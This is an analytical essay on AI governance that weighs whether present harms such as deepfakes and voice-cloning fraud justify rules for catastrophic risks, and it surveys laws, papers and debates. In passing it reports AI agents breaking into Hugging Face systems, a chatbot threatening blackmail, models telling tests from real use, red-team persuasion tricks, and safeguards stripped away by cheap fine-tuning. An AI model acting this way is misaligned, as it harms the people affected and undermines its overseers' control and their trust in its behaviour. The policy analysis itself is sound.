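# Do present AI harms justify building rules now for future catastrophic risks?

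## What the question asks

AI governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through laws, public agencies, technical standards and duties on the companies that build it. Most of the current argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can do many jobs, including writing, coding, making images and operating a computer. People already lose money and reputations to the misuse of these systems. Many researchers expect later systems to be capable of far greater damage, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. Some people think present harms are a reason to start building rules for future disasters. Others would wait for direct evidence of what would cause such disasters, and doubt that a deepfake or a voice-cloning scam is such evidence. A third group wants governments to help present victims first.

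### Three terms

A present harm is documented damage that AI systems cause now. Sexual deepfakes are a clear case, because identifying the victim and the tool requires no forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

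A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) must contribute to it in one of a few listed ways. One of these is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so a model that coached a novice through releasing a deadly pathogen would be a standard example. The number of casualties is a convention. New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people, but was later amended to use California's term,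 according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The words "single incident" probably matter more than the number, because a year of voice-cloning scams could cost a billion dollars without any one scam coming close to the threshold.

A governance framework is the set of laws, agencies, standards and duties through which a society oversees a technology. SB 53 is a modest example. Wharton, the business school, calls it the first US statute focused squarely on AI safety in *SB 53*. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), the statute requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers. These are process rules, which govern how a developer works. Substantive rules govern what a developer may build or release. New York's law originally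 included a substantive rule that banned deploying a frontier model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that ban and a requirement for audits. Rules for catastrophic risks can therefore differ greatly, and it takes much more evidence to justify stopping a company's product than to justify requiring a document from it.

### What is known and what is not

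The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared inventory of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries, and it makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capability. It leaves out privacy, copyright and bias, which the previous edition covered, and so omits discrimination, one of the present harms people argue about most.

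Within that scope, fraud and fake imagery are the best-established problems. Criminals have used cloned voices and faked video to get executives to transfer millions, and to get ordinary people to send smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. Investigators have confirmed such cases, but how often they happen is much less clear. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, victims are often too embarrassed to come forward, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on frequency or severity. The usual contrast between measured present harms and speculative future ones is therefore somewhat overstated.

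Criminal groups and state-linked attackers are also already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remained unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

The evidence on biological weapons comes largely from tests. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. This does not prove that the models would help, and it is still hard to say how far material barriers would stop a novice even with a model's help.

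Loss of control is the least certain of these risks and potentially the most severe. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. It would require a system capable enough to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Some systems had already shown misaligned behaviour, such as a chatbot that produced a blackmail threat against a user, but Bengio and colleagues thought it unclear whether these early examples foreshadowed anything worse. They also judged that systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities.

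Their evidence stops in December 2025 and is now dated on this risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, studied the case. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three conditions had come together in a real system. The panel still declined to give a probability or a date for severe loss of control in the brief itself, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

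### Two dilemmas about timing

Governments have to decide while the evidence is this incomplete, a predicament Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench useless or even harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime.

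Compute thresholds show how an early rule can become outdated. Some current rules determine which duties apply to a model by how much computing power its developer used to train it. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting also has a risk, because major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

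Waiting does not guarantee more evidence. Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in the real world, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and developers keep much of what they know private. The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

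The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge described a general version, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change early on, when its effects are hard to predict. By the time wide use has revealed those effects, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

AI fits both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of the ignorance in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of that time about how a dangerous one might behave. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The entrenchment is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose developers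 publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. Even where developers keep control, a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and repairing one of them after deployment disrupts everything that depends on it.

Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues worry that bad rules will become entrenched too, so their dilemma better supports those who would wait. Collingridge's version also suggests that a society eventually learns what it needs to know from widespread use, though late and after bearable harm. With a catastrophic risk, society might learn it only from the catastrophe itself. Supporters of anticipatory governance, the practice of building the capacity to foresee and manage a technology's effects before they are settled, start from this problem.

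If present AI harms provide early information about future catastrophic risks, governments don't have to choose between making rules without evidence and acting late. Otherwise, the case for early rules needs other grounds, and there are several possible ones.

### Four meanings of "justify"

People who say that present harms justify preparing for catastrophe may be making any of four claims, often without saying which.

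One claim is that what is happening now is evidence of what is likely to happen later. Amodei argues this way from the Hugging Face break-in. He concedes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a group of agents with greater capabilities and a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The inference assumes that capability increases while misalignment stays roughly constant. It weakens if developers get better at alignment as their models improve, or if defences improve just as fast. It also requires the incident to be a precursor, a smaller event that shares part of the causal path to a larger accident. A sexual deepfake is not a precursor of loss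 of control, because the software did what a person asked.

The claim about shared rules does not depend on such a prediction. It is only that some measures work against both kinds of danger, so governments can adopt them to help present victims and have them in place if something worse comes. This is part of a broader claim, complementarity, that work on present harms and preparation for catastrophic risks strengthen each other. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats and the ability to generate child sexual abuse material. A duty to disclose training data could help a regulator with both. Warning labels on AI-generated video, however, address only one kind of danger. In one study they raised people's accuracy at identifying such videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, which is a modest help against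 deception but no help against a pathogen. The shared-rules claim therefore justifies only rules that work against both present harms and catastrophic risks.

On another view, present harms matter because they create the political support needed to pass laws, whatever they reveal about the future. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Six weeks later, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called the recent incidents a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to agree on a slower pace (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Public alarm can explain why a law passes,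 but it is a weak reason to think the law is good, since a scandal can help pass a bad bill as easily as a sound one. It is useful to people who already have other reasons to believe that rules are needed.

The last claim is that whoever has a moral duty to act on present harms also has one to act on catastrophic risks. Its best support is probably a market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person, the victim is harmed but the developer is not, so the developer has too little incentive to prevent it. If that is why a government should step in, the same reasoning covers an accident with thousands of victims. One objection is that duties depend on likelihood as well as severity, and nobody can state the likelihood of a catastrophe with confidence. Different people may also have different duties. Just Security's *Weighing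 the Risks*, a 2023 commentary, assigned bias and worker exploitation mainly to governments, and gave AI researchers the larger part in preventing uncontrollable systems. It urged everyone to work at the same time, which supports doing both but doesn't show that one duty follows from the other.

An argument can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Voice-cloning fraud provides almost no evidence about loss of control, but it may be a good reason for an incident-reporting rule that would also cover runaway agents. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, so it adds little to what governments owe present victims, but it is much better evidence about control. Objections also apply only to particular senses. If someone wants incident reporting because of fraud, objecting that loss of control is speculative doesn't address their argument.

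### The dispute since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause on the most advanced AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from real victims, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, in its own letter, asked people to focus on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law. He ordered an expert report, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, as CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes, and SB 53 followed in 2025. In 2026 pressure began to come from inside the industry. In July more than 1,200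 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for help in building the tools to slow development if necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, while the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared the worry about a commercial race but objected to letting the head of the leading company set the pace. Governments also disagreed. More than 20 countries signed a letter insisting that AI remain under human control, while President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as the Center for AI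 Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, still opposing a full pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticized it from the other direction, because he wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to buy time for a deal with China.

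## The case that present and future risks need the same institutions

Three US law professors have argued that work on present AI harms and preparation for catastrophic risks complement each other. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) responded to people who thought regulators had to choose between the two. They set out the details in a law review article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024). By systemic regulation they mean rules on AI as a technology, including how companies research and build it, in addition to rules on particular uses such as hiring.

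1. Present harms can originate at any stage of an AI system's life, so preventing them takes oversight of design, training, deployment and later modification.
2. Catastrophic risks can originate at the same stages and need the same oversight.
3. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to meet a new danger, which is easier than writing one from nothing.
4. Concern about either kind of danger brings supporters and reasons to the cause of regulating AI.
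5. Acting on one kind of danger rarely gets in the way of acting on the other.

They conclude that governments should regulate AI systemically with both kinds of danger in view, and don't have to choose.

Two examples from Arbel and colleagues show that both present and future dangers can enter an AI system away from the point of use. Amazon's hiring algorithm marked down women because it had learned from records in which the company hired men more often, so the fault entered during training, before any recruiter used the system. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers stripped the safeguards from a Meta model by fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further. The fine-tuning cost about $200, while the original training had cost an estimated $5 million. The altered model then gave advice on recreating a deadly pandemic virus, though Arbel and colleagues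 concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. A regulator who watched only the intended uses of these systems would have learned of both problems late. However, the examples don't show that both kinds of danger need the same checks at each stage.

Arbel and colleagues also thought that a separate law for every risk might prove too slow and costly, and would leave gaps. US state lawmakers have since largely taken this approach, introducing more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacting almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Legislators can therefore pass separate laws for many risks, but these counts don't show how many gaps remain.

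The claim about amendment is plausible, because a legislature that already has definitions and a responsible agency has less to argue about. But legislators can use amendments to weaken a law, as New York's did with the RAISE Act.

Arbel and colleagues expect fear of catastrophe to win support for AI regulation from people who would not normally care about discrimination or privacy, and to bring money and political momentum. They compare AI to climate change, citing a study in which people who had noticed the immediate effects of climate change were more likely to report changing their minds about the problem as a whole. They think concern about present harms and concern about future ones increase each other, but the study supports only the effect of present harms on concern about future ones. The comparison also makes the case for AI policy look a little stronger than it is, because extreme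 weather and long-term warming have a common physical cause, and it is less clear that a biased hiring tool and a runaway agent do.

This argument mainly supports the shared-rules sense of "justify", one of the four senses, through its claims about stages and amendment. Its claim about supporters belongs to the political sense. One strength of the argument is that none of its five premises requires a deepfake or a biased algorithm to be evidence of a coming disaster.

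### Red teaming as a worked example

The main example in Tokson and colleagues is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. A state that wants to stop chatbots from producing abuse might require every developer to red-team a model before release and report the results. The testers ask for abusive text directly, and when the model refuses, they try to persuade it, perhaps by making the request part of a story. Each success reveals a toxic output and shows how easily a user can manipulate the model. The same trick might extract instructions for a weapon. The testers also learn how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains.

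If the legislature later becomes worried about pathogens, it can add biology to the list of required tests. This saves time because developers will already have a testing routine, and the state will already have a legal right to the results and someone to read them.

Other parts of a red-teaming requirement would not carry over from present harms to catastrophic risks. A tester who can recognise abuse may be unable to judge a virology protocol, so the state would need different experts. Some dangers may not appear in tests, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported. A duty to test also does not settle what happens when a model fails. A company might reasonably release a chatbot that is occasionally rude after fixing the worst cases, but a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen may have to stay unreleased. Red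 teaming is therefore a much better argument for a shared testing procedure than for a shared release standard. Different parts of other measures would carry over, so the claim that both kinds of risk need the same rules has to be checked for each rule.

### One policy, different reasons

An older proposal, in Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021), requires less agreement. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. They recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable for now and a shared practical problem is urgent.

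Norms for publishing AI research are one of their four candidate areas. People worried about criminals and misinformation want researchers to consider misuse before they release a model, and so do people worried about the eventual open release of much more advanced systems. The two groups can support the same norm without adopting each other's concerns. The other three areas are the integrity of public debate, protection from opaque systems that shape what people believe, and military AI, where activists and lawyers with both outlooks had already worked together for years.

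This version supports the shared-rules sense and deliberately avoids the evidential one. Stix and Maas note that researchers disagree about whether the failures of present systems are small-scale previews of later trouble, but their proposal doesn't require settling that question before acting. They also claim that experts have more political influence when they present a united front. They contrast the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the biologists who agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA in 1975, with the nanotechnology researchers who quarrelled in public in the early 2000s. Three selected cases are weak evidence for this claim, and the missile treaty also depended on two superpowers being willing to sign it.

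Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. Because the parties never examine where their reasons diverge, they cannot tell which new question will break the agreement. A quick deal on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. The worst outcome is agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute without producing any action. Process rules carry this risk. For example, both camps can support a duty to publish a safety framework and then disagree once they have to decide what it must contain.

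### Common causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied to critics by arguing that present and future harms have the same causes, and named two. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a US health system wanted to allocate care by need, but its algorithm used past spending to measure need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

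If this is right, it supports the claim that present harms justify future rules in the evidential sense more directly than the lawyers' argument does, because a present harm would show that a cause of future catastrophe is already at work. The shared cause would also support shared rules, since removing it would reduce both dangers. Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more spending on safety relative to capability.

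How far the argument holds depends on how broadly one describes the causes. The health algorithm and a hypothetical system that resists shutdown both do something their designers did not intend. But someone who notices the health algorithm's faulty measure of need can replace it without the algorithm resisting, whereas the hypothetical system is dangerous because attempts to correct it might fail. The other major example, the Dutch tax authority that used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, fits "limited accountability" well but "competitive pressure" badly, since a tax authority has no competitors. Limited accountability is probably the stronger of the two common causes, and it is the one a legislature can more easily address.

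### Present harm as part of the path

A present harm might also help cause a later catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example.

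One of their paths leads from social media to a worse pandemic, and it requires no AI system more capable than those of 2022. Platforms make their money from advertising, so they build recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, to maximise engagement. Emotionally charged posts hold people's attention, so the systems promote them. Users become more polarised, and misinformation spreads more easily among them. Some lose trust in political institutions and health advice. When a dangerous virus appears, fewer people quarantine, wear masks or accept a vaccine, and the outbreak becomes worse.

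The early steps have better evidence, since there were many cases of online misinformation about vaccines during Covid-19. The step from a worse pandemic to an existential one is conjecture, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves call any ranking of risks from their diagram of such paths speculative. Ord's definition of a risk factor is also easy to satisfy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, less than the average McDonald's restaurant. That small budget is also a risk factor, and perhaps an easier one to fix.

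The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have been building up for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

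One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how fast Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the example also supports the objection, because those economies did not collapse permanently. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, which is a fair case for research but leaves the likelihood of the scenario unknown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a later paper on existential risk from incremental AI development, traces the general idea behind the scenario to Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that near-term choices might commit humanity to a slow decline.

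Both accounts support a strong form of the evidential sense, because present harms would be early parts of the catastrophe as well as signs of it. They also support the moral sense, since someone with a duty to prevent the catastrophe would have a duty to reduce the harms that lead to it. But they mostly use a possible catastrophe to justify more action on present harms, which is the reverse of the question about rules for future risks. For the pandemic path, the natural remedies are rules for recommender systems and a health service that people trust, and a safety law for frontier models would do little.

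Kasirzadeh draws a similar distinction between institutions. She wants centralised control for decisive risks, comparable to the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict development protocols. For accumulative risks, she wants many sectoral bodies that share data and watch for a build-up, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She would join the two in a tiered framework, so present and future risks would belong to one system, but different institutions would do much of the work.

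### Are shared rules enough?

A rule can help with two dangers without being sufficient for either. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt observed that the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, mainly targeted immediate risks and did much less about long-term ones. A government could adopt every rule that helps with both kinds of risk and still have nobody with the power to halt a dangerous training run.

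Arbel and colleagues can reasonably reply that they claimed only that many such rules are appropriate first steps. They accept that some laws should address only discrimination or fraud, and others only self-improving AI or autonomous weapons. The argument survives with this more modest conclusion, which justifies starting with the shared rules. Anything stronger, such as a licence for frontier training, needs a separate defence. Kolt instead relies on the moral claim that policymakers are responsible for both immediate and longer-term risks, though neither responsibility follows from the other.

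### When the money runs out

An agreement to address both present and future risks is easiest to keep when nobody has to say how much effort each should get. If a new agency can hire only ten specialists, it has to decide how many will investigate biased lending and how many will test models for dangerous biological knowledge. Its supporters then have to return to the disagreement about priorities that they had set aside.

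*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) finds that people who work on AI ethics and people who work on AI alignment agree about competitive pressure, limited accountability and many policy proposals. They differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. This leads them to disagree about how to divide resources, whether one side's gain is the other's loss, and which rules are proportionate. Their values also differ, as the ethics group gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged and the alignment group to the largest number of people, including future generations.

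AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together, which suggests that the coalition would start from a weak base. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,536 papers and found 95.4% disengaged from the other field. Only 32 were openly confrontational. They also found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which gives them some common ground. But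 they warn that groups can share a venue and look united while talking past each other.

These numbers measure how academics write papers, which is quite different from how legislators assemble a majority. A fairness researcher who never mentions loss of control may still support a bill that covers it. Whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other is also an open empirical question. The agreement should be fairly strong on reporting duties, which cost the public little, and weaker on anything that needs a large budget or forces a regulator to rank the dangers.

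### Does the argument need present harms?

Someone who takes catastrophe seriously may find all of this irrelevant, because if the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of preventing it justifies a rule, whatever AI is doing to people now. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Even at that level, with eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is 800 lives.

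A rule is worth having if the expected catastrophic loss it prevents, plus its benefit to present victims, exceeds its cost. The objection is that someone who thinks the prevented loss alone exceeds the cost does not need present harms to justify the rule. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes a popular view of this kind, that AI safety should focus exclusively on existential risks because the stakes are highest. Arbel and colleagues also make an argument from worst cases that does not depend on present harms.

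The objection is correct, but it also applies in reverse. For someone who thinks d is zero, B alone has to justify the rule, and catastrophe is the unnecessary premise. Both reasons are needed only where neither is enough by itself. Many people, and probably many legislators, are in that position on many rules, because they think catastrophe is possible but would not spend much to prevent it. Complementarity is an argument addressed to them. It can also hold together a majority whose members disagree about d.

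A second reply is that the value of d cannot be inferred from a large L. Price shows when to take a risk seriously, but not which rule would reduce it. A rule that slowed careful developers and left careless ones alone might even make d negative, and a large L would then make the rule very bad. Estimates of catastrophic risk can also differ widely. Before the Challenger disaster, Price recounts, NASA's managers put the chance of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Present harms at least provide a way to test whether a measure such as auditing works. Brauner and Chan note that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition.

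*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* adopts a third reply, which comes from the accumulation account. If declining prosperity and impaired learning can build up into a catastrophe, reducing them now increases d, and B and d are no longer separate quantities. Someone who accepts only the decisive kind of catastrophe has no reason to accept this reply. Price's principle makes the objection possible, but he still wants the same community to handle short-term and long-term risks. He argues that decisions made now will constrain later ones, and that splitting the work risks inefficient specialisation.

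## The case for building institutions before a catastrophe

A government preparing for a possible catastrophe has to decide what to build before it knows what the catastrophe would look like. Researchers who studied nanotechnology in the 2000s faced a similar problem. They proposed building up a society's ability to notice trouble and respond to it, and leaving most of the specific rules for later.

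### Foresight without forecasts

Much of the early work on anticipatory governance came from the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. The center described it as a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity depends on three activities. Foresight means working out several plausible futures, engagement means involving the public in deliberating about them, and integration means bringing social scientists and humanities scholars into scientific and engineering research while it is under way.

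For AI agents that can run laboratory experiments, foresight might produce one scenario in which a novice uses them to make a pathogen, and another in which hospitals come to depend on them and cannot cope when they fail. Members of the public would discuss which of these dangers they would accept, and for what benefits. A social scientist working alongside the developers might point out that nobody in the company has the authority to delay a launch, while this is still easy to fix.

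*Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) treats foresight as a way to understand uncertainty strategically, so that people can learn from it together. Forecasters, by contrast, try to identify the most likely future, and a policy built on a wrong forecast may be useless. Preparing for a scenario can be worthwhile even if the scenario never happens. An agency that had prepared for AI-assisted pathogens could use the same staff and powers to respond to sabotage of a power grid.

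Anticipatory governance also differs from a ban, which settles in advance what people may not build. After thinking through possible futures, people may want a ban, a subsidy, or a change in the design. Guston, who led much of this work, wanted to extend the discussion beyond the traditional focus on risk, so people may also object for reasons other than danger. In a later presentation, Guston (2012) held that citizens should have "anticipatory, engaged, and integrated experiences" of new technologies, as scientists do.

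The approach has limits. Selin concedes that social scientists have found it daunting to grasp complex futures. Someone also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to prepare for, and people disagree about that for AI. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston claims only that these capacities can help to push technology in a more humane direction, and he allows that they may not be a complete solution. That is a good argument for hiring people and starting conversations early, but it doesn't establish which legal powers a legislature should create.

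### Gaps in the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues for acting early, in reply to politicians and researchers who wanted AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. The paper agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that the evidence available at any moment is biased, so a government that relies on it alone will systematically neglect some risks.

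One bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company worked on patching the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that had led to it. The failure was an opportunity to learn without harm, but publishing the details was not in Microsoft's public relations interest.

Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure. They can usually spot a model insulting a demographic group and train it to stop, but the trained model still shows subtler, harder-to-find biases in the words and ideas it associates with different people. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A policymaker who saw those scores rise might conclude that models were becoming safer when they were only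 becoming more capable.

The third bias favours harms that have happened before. Casper and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches made it easier to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per launch, as NASA's engineers thought, the probability of nine successes was about 91%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought, the probability was almost 100%. The record was nearly as likely under either estimate, so it was little help in choosing between them. A few generations of frontier models without a mass-casualty incident are weak evidence of safety for the same reason, and weaker still if the next generation can do things that earlier ones could not.

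The AI industry also does much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a major AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that values related to performance greatly outnumbered those related to ethics or users' rights.

Because of these biases, a lack of evidence for a risk is a weaker reason to think the risk is small than it would be if independent researchers had looked everywhere and found nothing. But the biases do not show how large the neglected risks are. A hidden risk may be small, and a company can sometimes gain by exaggerating a danger, if that persuades legislators to burden its rivals.

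### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that how a government should respond to missing evidence depends on the kind of rule it is considering. They distinguish substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule helps produce the missing information.

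The harm done by a badly chosen threshold for computing power depends on what the rule requires. If a government forbids the release of any model trained with more than a certain amount, a threshold set too low keeps harmless and useful products off the market. If it only makes developers register those models, the same threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider negligible beside the risks. They consider only thresholds that cover too many models, but a threshold that ignores computing power used at run time can also cover too few. Officials may then wrongly believe they are watching the whole frontier. Continuing to revise the threshold seems a better response than doing without a register.

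Process and substance are harder to separate in practice. A requirement that an outside body test every model is formally a process rule, but if only a few testers are qualified and each test takes four months, it has the effect of a four-month ban on release.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that they consider process-based and useful whichever risk turns out to matter most. They also checked which of these measures Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US had adopted by February 2025. The table groups the measures by purpose and shows how many of the seven jurisdictions they counted as having each one fully in place.

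| Purpose | Measures, with the number of jurisdictions out of seven |
|---|---|
| Knowing which systems exist | Registration of frontier models (3); basic information and intended uses (1); records of computing resources (0) |
| Finding risks and harms | A public AI institute (5); internal risk assessments (3); independent risk assessments (0); monitoring after release (1); incident reports (2) |
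| Recording precautions | Plans to reduce risks (1); security measures (1); shutdown procedures (1) |
| Making the records matter | Access for regulators and, in redacted form, the public (0); power for courts to compare developers' records (0); whistleblower protection (2) |
| Tracing AI output | Labels on AI-generated content (1) |

The EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and five partly in place. No other jurisdiction had more than three fully in place, and the UK and the US each had only a public institute. The count overstates Brazil's total because it treats a bill that only the Senate had passed as enacted. It is also out of date for the US, where California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws.

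Nine of the measures only require developers to write something down. Casper and colleagues think this matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to keep records. Lawyers commonly advise employees not to record dangers, since a jury may later take an engineer's email about a fault as evidence that the company knew. If every developer has to keep such records and a court can compare them, a careless developer will look bad beside its competitors, so working carefully becomes legally safer.

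The effect depends on whether the records describe what the company does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. That is an argument for outside auditors and whistleblowers, who can tell a regulator when a company's practice differs from its documents.

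### Agreeing on a response in advance

Good records don't stop a dangerous project. An if-then commitment goes further because the parties agree now on what they will do if specified evidence appears. A sceptic who expects the evidence never to appear gives up little by agreeing. If it does appear, the parties can act sooner because they have already argued about the response.

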